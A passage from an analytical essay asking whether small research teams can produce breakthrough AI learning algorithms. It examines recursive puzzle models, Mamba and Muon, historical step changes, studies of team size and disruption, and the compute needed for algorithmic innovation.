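2. The slow module uses the result to update itself once, which gives the fast module a new starting point.
3. After a few of these cycles, the model produces a complete answer.
4. The model then goes over the problem again, up to 16 times, starting from its previous internal state. During training, it gets a correction after every pass.

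The two speeds imitate a feature of the brain, where some regions work more slowly than others. Four months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published a simpler design alone. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gives these scores, in per cent:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
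|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | unknown | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7 | 16.0 |

Training TRM for these puzzles took about three days on four H100s, or 12 GPU-days. AlexNet took about as many GPU-days, on far slower GPUs. So one person with modest hardware beat several well-known language models on them, though not the best one.

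### Where HRM's gain came from

ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that it keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the second. The first score is impressive for such a small model, and the drop from its score on the public puzzles was too small to suggest that HRM had merely overfitted to them. ARC Prize did not consider the 2% score meaningful progress.

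The testers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM, even though they had not tuned it. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The repeated passes mattered much more. Adding a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and using eight doubled the one-pass score. Most of the benefit came during training, since a model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher even when it answered in a single pass. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* had said relatively little about this outer loop, which resembles an older design called the universal transformer.

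Later work supports this finding. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), several looped models, including transformers, kept correcting their answers over 16 steps, while models without loops still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that TRM gets most of its accuracy on these puzzles at the first step. Another 10.75 points come from answering up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote.

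### Why a high puzzle score can be narrow

When HRM and TRM answer a puzzle, their input is the new grid and the puzzle's identification number, without its examples. They learn which rule goes with each number during training, so the training data has to include the examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers. If TRM gets a blank or random number instead, its accuracy falls to zero.

Training on the test puzzles' examples is legitimate, but it makes the models very specialised. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its skill therefore came from training on examples from the same puzzles it was tested on. To solve a new puzzle, it has to be trained again.

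TRM is just as specialised in other respects. The version that solved 87% of very hard Sudokus solved none of the hard mazes. Doubling the number of layers lowered the Sudoku score to about 80%, probably because 1,000 training puzzles were too few for a larger network. This makes sense when data is scarce, but it gives no reason to expect a giant TRM to be a good general-purpose model.

An ordinary transformer can also match these scores. Vakde trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card, using the same kind of practice on test puzzles (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Case and Danger used a program with no neural network to score 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, well above TRM's 7.8% (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

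TRM won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, where the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 24%. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Small models have also improved a great deal, and a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard. But *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 87.2% on that leaderboard using a free 176-billion-parameter language model, compressed to run on four modest graphics cards. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

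### HRM learns language

Sapient has since applied its design to text, which is a much better test of generality. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 84.5% on school-level maths problems. They call it competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much compute.

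Those figures do not measure the gain from the architecture, because HRM-Text also changed the training. Most language models begin with raw text from the web. HRM-Text saw only instructions paired with responses, learned to predict only the responses, and could look at all of an instruction at once instead of only the earlier words. The paper adds these changes one at a time, with the same training compute:

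| Model and training | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, predicts the whole text | 40.6 |
| Transformer, predicts only the response | 47.7 |
| Transformer, also sees the whole instruction at once | 53.2 |
| HRM with both changes | 60.7 |

The training changes produced 12.6 of the 20 points, and the architecture produced the other 7.5. A larger transformer trained with the same compute reached 56.7%, only 4 points below HRM. Training on questions and answers may also help more with exams than with other uses of a language model.

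A 4-point lead could still be valuable if it grew with scale, as the transformer's lead over the LSTM did. HRM-Text was trained with 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute, so the experiment provides little evidence about a frontier-scale run. Sapient also ran these tests itself, whereas outsiders tested the original HRM.

### Pathway's cheap reasoning

Another alternative comes from Pathway, a company that calls its designs "post-transformer". Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 that Pathway's new model, BDH-CQ, cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model.

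BDH-CQ avoids HRM's dependence on identification numbers. It reads a puzzle's examples when it is time to answer, and stores what it learns in a memory. It then works on the answer in repeated steps, without putting its reasoning into words:

new memory = update(old memory, next example)

new working state = refine(old working state, memory)

The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can attempt a new puzzle without more training, which is closer to what people do. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version with 150 million parameters solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 each. Running HRM cost ARC Prize $1.48 per puzzle, mostly because it had to train on the puzzles first.

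The comparison with OpenAI is less impressive than the headline suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher on its low setting, at 34.2%. Pathway calculated its own cost from the rental price of the hardware, but based OpenAI's cost on the price customers are charged, which can include a profit. Elsewhere, the paper gives a cost of about $0.0027 for the standard setting that scored 29.5%, which would make the cost advantage about threefold instead of elevenfold.

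The model's abilities are also uneven. It learned new colour codes from examples and applied them correctly in all 96 trials. It was nearly perfect at sorting up to five bars by height, but got only 8 of 24 trials right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. Given one eight-bar example, it got about half of the eight-bar problems right.

Two people outside Pathway, both co-authors of the paper, reproduced the 29.5% without access to the model's parameters. Pathway keeps the exact design secret, so nobody else can run an analysis like ARC Prize's to find out which part of the design is responsible for the result. The paper says that early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but gives no data. If the scaling is transformer-like, BDH-CQ's advantage may stay about the same size as models grow, instead of widening.

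### SubQ, Mamba and long texts

The computation a transformer needs for attention grows with the square of the text's length, a known weakness that some alternatives target. In May 2026 the startup Subquadratic launched SubQ, a language model meant to avoid this quadratic growth, and raised €26.8 million. The company advertised inputs of up to 12 million tokens.

The data company Appen confirmed part of SubQ's claimed gains in June, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026). But it only tested texts of up to 2 million tokens, and by 20 June nobody had published measurements at 12 million. The gap matters because ordinary attention would need 36 times as much computation for a text six times as long. Even a successful test at 12 million tokens would show that SubQ handles long texts efficiently, but not that it reasons better than other models.

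The best-studied design of this kind is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023. It is a state-space model, meaning it keeps a running summary of fixed size, much as an LSTM does, but it can process a whole text in parallel during training. It also learns which words to keep in the summary and which to let fade.

In 2024 Waleffe and colleagues at NVIDIA compared Mamba with the transformer at a scale few small teams could afford. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, and the largest runs used over half as much compute as GPT-3's training. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but were worse at copying details from earlier in a text, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by 2.65 points on average across 12 standard tests.

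Two people had therefore found something useful that still worked in a large test, but it became a component of other models. AI21, IBM and NVIDIA have all released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The same could happen to looping or to Pathway's memory. A frontier lab can add a good idea to its existing models, as Greenblatt expects, which leaves the small team that found it with no lead.

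### Muon, which kept the transformer

Muon succeeded much faster than any of these designs, partly because it asks developers to change so little. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. Keller Jordan and six colleagues described it in a blog post in December 2024, after Jordan had used it to set records in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. (AI agents now attempt such contests too.)

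A layer's parameters form a table of numbers, or matrix, and so do the adjustments to them. With ordinary optimizers, a few patterns tend to dominate each adjustment, and the rest barely register. Muon makes all the patterns about equally strong:

adjustment = U × S × Vᵀ → U × Vᵀ

U and V contain the patterns, and S contains their strengths. If one pattern has a strength of 10 and another 0.1, Muon sets both to about 1. Rare but useful patterns then have more influence on what the model learns. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do quickly.

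Muon made training about 1.35 times as fast on the contest's 124-million-parameter model. Jordan and colleagues also used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached GPT-2's level on a reasoning test in 10 hours on one eight-GPU machine, compared with 13.3 hours using AdamW, the standard optimizer.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested Muon, a method from a hobbyist contest, on larger models in February 2025. Moonshot had to add two fixes, but Muon then needed only about 52% of the compute that AdamW required, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. In July, less than a year after Muon was introduced, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens. The training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3, and was one of the largest openly documented.

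Other researchers have measured smaller gains. In 2025 a Stanford group tuned AdamW and its rivals equally carefully. They found that the best matrix-based optimizers, including Muon, trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. Part of the apparent gain in other studies may therefore come from a poorly tuned AdamW.

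Even the higher estimate, a 1.9-fold gain, equals only about seven months of progress if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated. A 1.1-fold gain equals about one month. Muon is good evidence that a few people can improve how frontier models train, but labs added it to transformers they were already building.

### The case for a different algorithm

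Some of the field's most accomplished researchers still think language models have specific weaknesses that more scaling won't fix, and several of them have started companies to look for a new way of learning.

Ilya Sutskever worked on AlexNet, neural translation and o1's foundations, so he probably understands scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that models generalise far worse than people do. For example, a model may do very well on a programming test but introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said research was becoming the bottleneck again. He also pointed out that the transformer experiments needed no more than 64 graphics cards.

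Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, shares Byrnes's objection to imitation and points out that animals learn from the consequences of their actions. He wants agents that keep learning throughout their lives, and has outlined a design called OaK in which an agent sets itself smaller problems, learns to solve them and uses the results to plan. He acknowledges that OaK needs better continual learning methods than currently exist. His objection to imitation applies less to reasoning models, but they normally stop learning once training ends.

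Yann LeCun argues that text is too thin a source of knowledge. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun's alternative learns from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf. In 2025 his former colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in a new laboratory. The model succeeded on a narrow task, and developing it took a large company's resources.

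Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, makes two of these complaints in an interview in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026). She says that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience and that putting every thought into words is a poor way to reason.

Models and people do differ in the ways these arguments describe, but that doesn't establish that the solution is a new architecture. Critics of neural networks also pointed out real weaknesses before 2012, and more data and compute removed many of them. On the other hand, the AlexNet team also persisted with a minority view, and it succeeded.

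### Whether a billion-dollar company is a small team

The new companies are much richer than the teams behind HRM and Mamba:

| Company | Founder | What it is trying | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and two others | Undisclosed, with an emphasis on better generalisation | $3 billion by November 2025 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Models that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data | $1.03 billion in March 2026 |
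| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led AlphaGo | Agents that learn by trial and error, without human examples | $1.1 billion in April 2026 |
| Core Automation | Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning at OpenAI | Models that learn continually from much less data | Sought $500 million to $1 billion in January 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and other former Google researchers | Automating machine-learning research | Backing and computing power from Google |

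Except for Discovery Loop, these companies are betting that people can find the algorithm before automated researchers do.

Some companies that can afford large experiments are close to being small teams by head count. Safe Superintelligence reportedly had about 20 employees in early 2025, and the founding work on an algorithm might involve only three or four of them. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, a billion dollars would rent about 57,000 advanced chips for a year, or pay for more than 160 training runs like that of DeepSeek-V3. A company with that much money could run a large experiment without a frontier lab's permission.

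So a discovery at one of these companies could count as the work of a small team, and formally even of an independent one, but it would be poor evidence that a few people without rich investors could do the same. Most of the founders also learned their trade at OpenAI, Google or Meta, and investors gave them a billion dollars largely because of their work there.

The money makes their ideas easier to judge. Supporters of HRM or BDH-CQ can say that nobody has given the design a fair test at full scale. A company with a billion dollars can pay for that test, although outsiders may not learn the result. Safe Superintelligence had not published a model or a method by the time Sutskever spoke to Patel, but that doesn't show whether its research has succeeded.

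## How often have small teams produced step changes?

Small teams wrote the founding papers for ten of thirteen famous advances in AI since 1986. But only two of the advances were methods from independent small teams that led their field straight away, before anyone had scaled them up. This history partly supports investors who give a company of twenty people a billion dollars, betting that small groups still make the biggest discoveries.

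### Thirteen candidates

Deep Q-learning trains a network to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to make pictures by pitting a network that produces fakes against one trained to detect them. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise step by step. Residual networks have shortcuts around their layers, which let engineers train much deeper networks. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins.

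The compute column compares the founding work with the largest training run published by then. Most of these figures rest on estimates for 123 milestone systems collected in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The last column gives the years from the founding paper until the method beat its rivals on an important task.

| Advance | Founding authors | Large company? | Compute against largest run | Measured jump | Years to lead |
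|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | 3 | Outside | No estimate | None on a shared test | 26 |
| LSTM (1997) | 2 | Outside | No estimate | Solved artificial tasks that earlier networks couldn't | 12 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | Outside | Largest yet, by about 8× | 3–6 years | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning (2013) | 7 | Outside (DeepMind, then a start-up) | Under 1/200 | Best on 6 of 7 Atari games | 0 |
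| GANs (2014) | 8 | Outside | About 2/5 | No clear lead at first | 4 |
| Neural translation (2014) | 3 | Outside | About 1/4 | About 2 years, in 2016 | 2 |
| Diffusion models (2015) | 4 | Outside | No estimate | No lead at first | 6 |
| Residual networks (2015) | 4 | Inside (Microsoft) | About 1/30 | Under 1 year | 0 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 20 | Inside (Google) | Largest yet | First win over a professional without a handicap | 0 |
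| Transformer (2017) | 8 | Inside (Google) | About 1/6,500 | About 2 years | 0 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 31 | Inside (OpenAI) | About 9/10 | No estimate in years | 0 |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 34 | Inside (Google) | Roughly 1/100 | From under 60 to 87 out of 100 on the hardest proteins | 0 |
| Reasoning models (2022) | 9 | Inside (Google) | Needs a frontier-scale base model | 1–4 years in mathematics | 2.5 |

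Several entries are debatable. Networks trained with backpropagation could read handwritten digits by 1989 but didn't beat other methods at recognising photographs until 2012. The translation row describes only one of two founding papers, the one by three academics. Three researchers at Berkeley published the version of diffusion that made it practical in 2020, five years after the original. The last row counts the nine people who wrote the chain-of-thought paper instead of o1's 21 foundational contributors.

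Many of the advances on this list are arguably not step changes. We can express the jump in years of earlier progress for only five of them, and one of those, residual networks, was ordinary. Residual networks cut the best ImageNet error rate from 6.7% to 3.6% in 2015, when it had been falling by about 36% a year. At that rate, the improvement would have taken 1.4 years, so residual networks arrived about five months early. Of the five, only AlexNet was at least three years ahead of the earlier trend however we draw it.

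### Three ways of counting

| Who made the advance | Number | Share | Per decade, 1986–2024 | Per decade, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any small team | 10 | 77% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| An independent small team | 7 | 54% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| An independent small team, with no later scaling | 2 | 15% | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The third count, which most closely matches the bypass claim, includes two cases, AlexNet and deep Q-learning. Translation is narrowly excluded because it took the lead only after a second small team improved it, although that team used modest hardware. Including it would raise the count to three, or 0.8 per decade. AlexNet labelled photographs and deep Q-learning trained a separate network for each game, so neither was a general-purpose system.

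The first two counts depend a good deal on which rows we trust:

| Change to the list | Small team | Independent | Independent, no later scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop GPT-3, which scaled up an existing design | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 (58%) | 2 (17%) |
| Drop the four methods that took four years or more to lead | 6 of 9 (67%) | 3 (33%) | 2 (22%) |
| Keep only the five jumps measured in years | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (20%) |
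| Treat DeepMind as a frontier lab, and o1's 21 people as the founders of reasoning models | 9 of 13 (69%) | 6 (46%) | 1 (8%) |

Small teams account for at least two-thirds of the events in every version, while the independent share ranges from a third to well over half. The third count never exceeds three events, so reclassifying one event can halve it.

Independent teams made the first seven advances, and people at large companies or frontier labs made the last six. The change came in 2015. Sevilla and colleagues date the start of a new class of training run to the same year, when firms began using 10 to 100 times as much compute as expected from the trend. Companies were also hiring the people who made such discoveries. Google bought the AlexNet team's company in 2013 and DeepMind in early 2014.

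But the break is less sharp than it looks. If we date diffusion models from the Berkeley paper, an independent team produced one of the advances in 2020, and independent researchers have since produced useful ideas such as Mamba and Muon. Recent discoveries may also need more time before their importance is clear. The seven independent advances took a median of four years to lead their fields, while the median for the six made inside companies was zero. If that delay still holds, an important idea published by a university group in 2024 might not stand out until 2028.

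Part of this difference comes from when each group publishes. A company can scale up a method privately and announce it once it succeeds, as Google did with AlphaGo. A university group usually publishes the idea first, then waits for better hardware or for a group with more money to scale it up. The wait was long before 2010 because training compute doubled only about every 21 months, by Sevilla and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, it grew roughly a hundredfold in the twelve years LSTMs took to win a major contest. BigGAN came four years after the original GAN, and three people trained it with about 6,000 times as much compute, using DeepMind's resources.

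### Hindsight, failures and missing names

Anyone who lists step changes already knows which ideas became famous. Sevilla and colleagues chose their milestone systems partly by historical importance and by whether the paper had more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI, which now maintains the dataset, also accepts models that cost over a million dollars to develop. That rule is sensible for tracking the industry, but using it to count small teams' contributions would favour large companies.

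People can also overlook small teams in hindsight. AlexNet gets its own row because people remember the contest it won, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that large improvements over earlier results were not rare before it. A group led from Brno University of Technology beat all competitors on a language test in 2010, and Cireşan and colleagues beat every traditional method in a contest to recognise traffic signs. By 2009, three years before AlexNet, Stanford researchers had trained a network on graphics cards with 100 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million.

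Failures are harder to find than successes. James Evans, a sociologist who studies scientific teams, says in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that "Most things are going to fail". If 1,000 independent teams had looked for better learning algorithms in each of the 38 years, seven successes would be one for about every 5,400 years of a team's work. That rate matters to anyone judging a particular start-up. The bypass route needs only one team somewhere to succeed, so the rate per decade is more useful for assessing it, and that rate already takes the failed teams into account.

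Ten authors is also a loose limit for a small team, since most AI papers have fewer. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that AI preprints written entirely by industry researchers averaged 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025. So small teams would write most of the famous papers even if team size made no difference. The three papers on the list with 20 or more authors are probably more unusual than the rest.

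Author lists can make the team behind an advance look smaller or larger than it was. The transformer's eight authors relied on chips and software that many other people at Google had built, and those people aren't listed as inventors. A long list may hide a small core team, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, because companies often credit everyone who prepared data or ran the hardware. If AlphaFold 2 or GPT-3 also began with a small core team, the first count is too low.

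Automated AI research has no comparable record yet, so it would be misleading to compare the ten discoveries by small teams with the few, or none, by automated researchers. Eleven of the thirteen advances came in the twelve years after 2012, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, automated research would still have a 40% chance of producing nothing on this scale in a single year. The history shows how productive small teams were while people did all the research, but not whether they were more productive than machines will be.

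### Jumps in other technologies

The record outside AI is longer. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' search for jumps in 37 technological trends (the project's full page counts 38). Ten events robustly produced jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

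The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that steepened towards the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Anyone who assumes steady exponential progress in AI while automated research is speeding it up could similarly overestimate how far ahead of its time an advance is.

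Such events were rare, even in these hand-picked trends. Grace puts the average rate at 0.1% per trend per year, so someone following ten AI benchmarks for ten years should expect about 0.1 of them. But they were large, and accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. The 0.1% rate also counts only jumps equal to a century or more of progress, and a new learning algorithm could transform AI with a jump equal to ten years.

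Features of products, such as the size of a ship, jumped far more often than measures of how well a product does its main job. The tables in AI Impacts (2015) show 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend for the first group and 0.3 for the second. None of the six trends in the second group had a jump of more than a century. A broad test of AI ability resembles the second group, while the score on one type of puzzle is closer to a feature. The first transatlantic cable shows a jump on a narrow measure, the speed of sending a short message. It was far faster than a ship for that, but slower for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

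Most of the ten events also needed a lot of money or material. The bomb project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The superconductor is a better comparison for an algorithm because it was a recipe that other laboratories could quickly copy. Nine researchers in Alabama and Texas found it in 1987, and it worked above 90 kelvin, although physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30. AI Impacts measured the jump as equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record temperature then rose about 14 times as fast as before. A small team with an idea can therefore produce a very large jump, at least in materials science. Even this discovery had a forerunner, a related material that had reached about 30 kelvin the year before.

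Other jumps happened when a steadily improving new technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for years before one could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane broke the record for the crossing, travelling about four times as fast as the best liner. Neural translation similarly improved for two years before it overtook phrase-based systems. An algorithm that starts out worse than language models could overtake them in the same way, and the jump would mainly surprise people who had watched only the leading systems.

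Large jumps could be more common in software than in other technologies. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, notes that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm, and that intelligence may have simple ingredients. The second point is close to Byrnes's argument about the cortex. If intelligence takes only a few steps to reach, each step should bring an enormous gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that many inventions have been simple, yet large jumps have been rare. We would need a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, even among inventions, to expect a large jump here.

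That reply is reasonable, but the record it relies on includes only two AI trends, chess and image recognition. The largest jump in chess was equal to about four years of progress, which Grace calls eye-catching because the trend was otherwise so smooth. Two trends are too few to show that progress in learning algorithms follows the same pattern as progress in bridges and ships.

### Are small teams more original?

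Research on scientific teams offers a much larger sample, though of a different kind. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

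A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and its references, and C the number that cite only its references. If A is 60, B is 20 and C is 120, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ (60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2.

The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that lone authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a heavily cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist on similar subjects. Small teams also waited longer for recognition, much like the independent teams in AI. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones.

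Wu and colleagues found that the pattern did not hold in engineering or in computer and information technology, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. Their data covered only journals, so it would have missed the conference papers that introduced AlexNet and the transformer.

Later critics doubt the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, show that scores fall as reference lists grow. An average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Each extra reference gives later authors another chance to cite the paper together with its sources, and adds more papers that cite only those sources. Teams grew over the same decades, so larger teams could seem less disruptive for reasons unrelated to their work. After controlling for this, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had a tiny effect,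 which turned positive from eight authors.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short for slow-starting work. When Lin, Li and Wu counted for ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, then ran 60 versions of the analysis that they considered equally defensible. Small teams were more disruptive in 58 of them, but only slightly. Going from two authors to seven lowered disruption by about 5% of a standard deviation. The gap between a typical scientist and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30% of a standard deviation, so who is on a team seems to matter far more than its size.

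The most recent challenge, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the finding. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until those papers had as many references as single-author papers. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption. Their new index, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results, also rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

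They tested both indices on prize-winning work, including papers that won computer science's "Test of Time" awards. The new index ranks a Test of Time winner above an ordinary paper 94% of the time, compared with 55% for the old one. This is good evidence that the old index misses important papers in computing, but weaker evidence that the new one measures disruption, because a paper also scores well just by becoming much more famous than the work it cites, as prize-winning papers usually do.

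*A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) gives Wu and colleagues some support without relying on citation counts. It compares the meaning of each paper with the meanings of its references and of the papers that later cite it. The larger the team, the closer these meanings tend to be. A paper that stays close to earlier work may still be a breakthrough, though. The transformer, for example, used an attention method that was already three years old.

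This dispute matters less for the bypass route than it seems to, because nearly all the teams being compared would count as small in AI. More than three-quarters of the papers in Leibel and Bornmann's sample had between two and seven authors, and Huang and Xie grouped together all papers with ten or more. The Nobel Prize-winning papers that Huang and Xie cite as the work of larger teams had 6.45 authors on average, fewer than the transformer paper.

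## How much compute would a new algorithm need?

A team with a new learning algorithm needs compute to discover it, to show that it beats well-tuned alternatives, and to train a highly capable system with it. These amounts can differ greatly. The experiments in the transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while GPT-3, which used the same basic design, took about 7,500 times as much.

### Discovery on a few chips

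Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the training runs in the original paper, including tests of variants, and recorded the hardware used. In these examples, the last column assumes that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum:

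| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into fragments | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 8 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30 years |

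The transformer paper's experiments would cost about $80 at late-2026 prices. About half of the 36 innovations used no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

Nine innovations used negligible compute, mostly because they made an existing calculation run faster, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But some needed a lot of hardware at once. Researchers used a cluster as powerful as about 480 H100s to test one method of splitting a model across chips.

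Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips became cheaper. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each used at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would now cost about $135,000. If the trend continues, the median compute per innovation will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

This doesn't prove that good ideas now require more compute, because researchers with more hardware tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they have to. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, earlier research that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They are too low as estimates of the total compute used, but may be too high for a team that tried to use as little as possible. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, but Muon, which came too late for Barnett's list, emerged from a contest to train a tiny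 model.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A team with few chips could try to compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this trade-off in how AI companies responded to falling compute prices. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another as their relative prices change:

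ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2.58, the company will use about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6), which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. If σ is 0, compute per employee won't change, just as a taxi company still needs a driver for every car on the road no matter how cheap cars get.

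Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and their two models gave opposite answers. The basic model gave a σ of 2.58. The other model assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs, so a company whose research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can't run any more of these experiments than before. This model gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

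Both results rely on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The second model requires a measurement of the number of frontier-scale experiments, but this assumption fixes that number, and they warn that the model's estimate could be badly wrong. If the first model were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed its answer, but it did.

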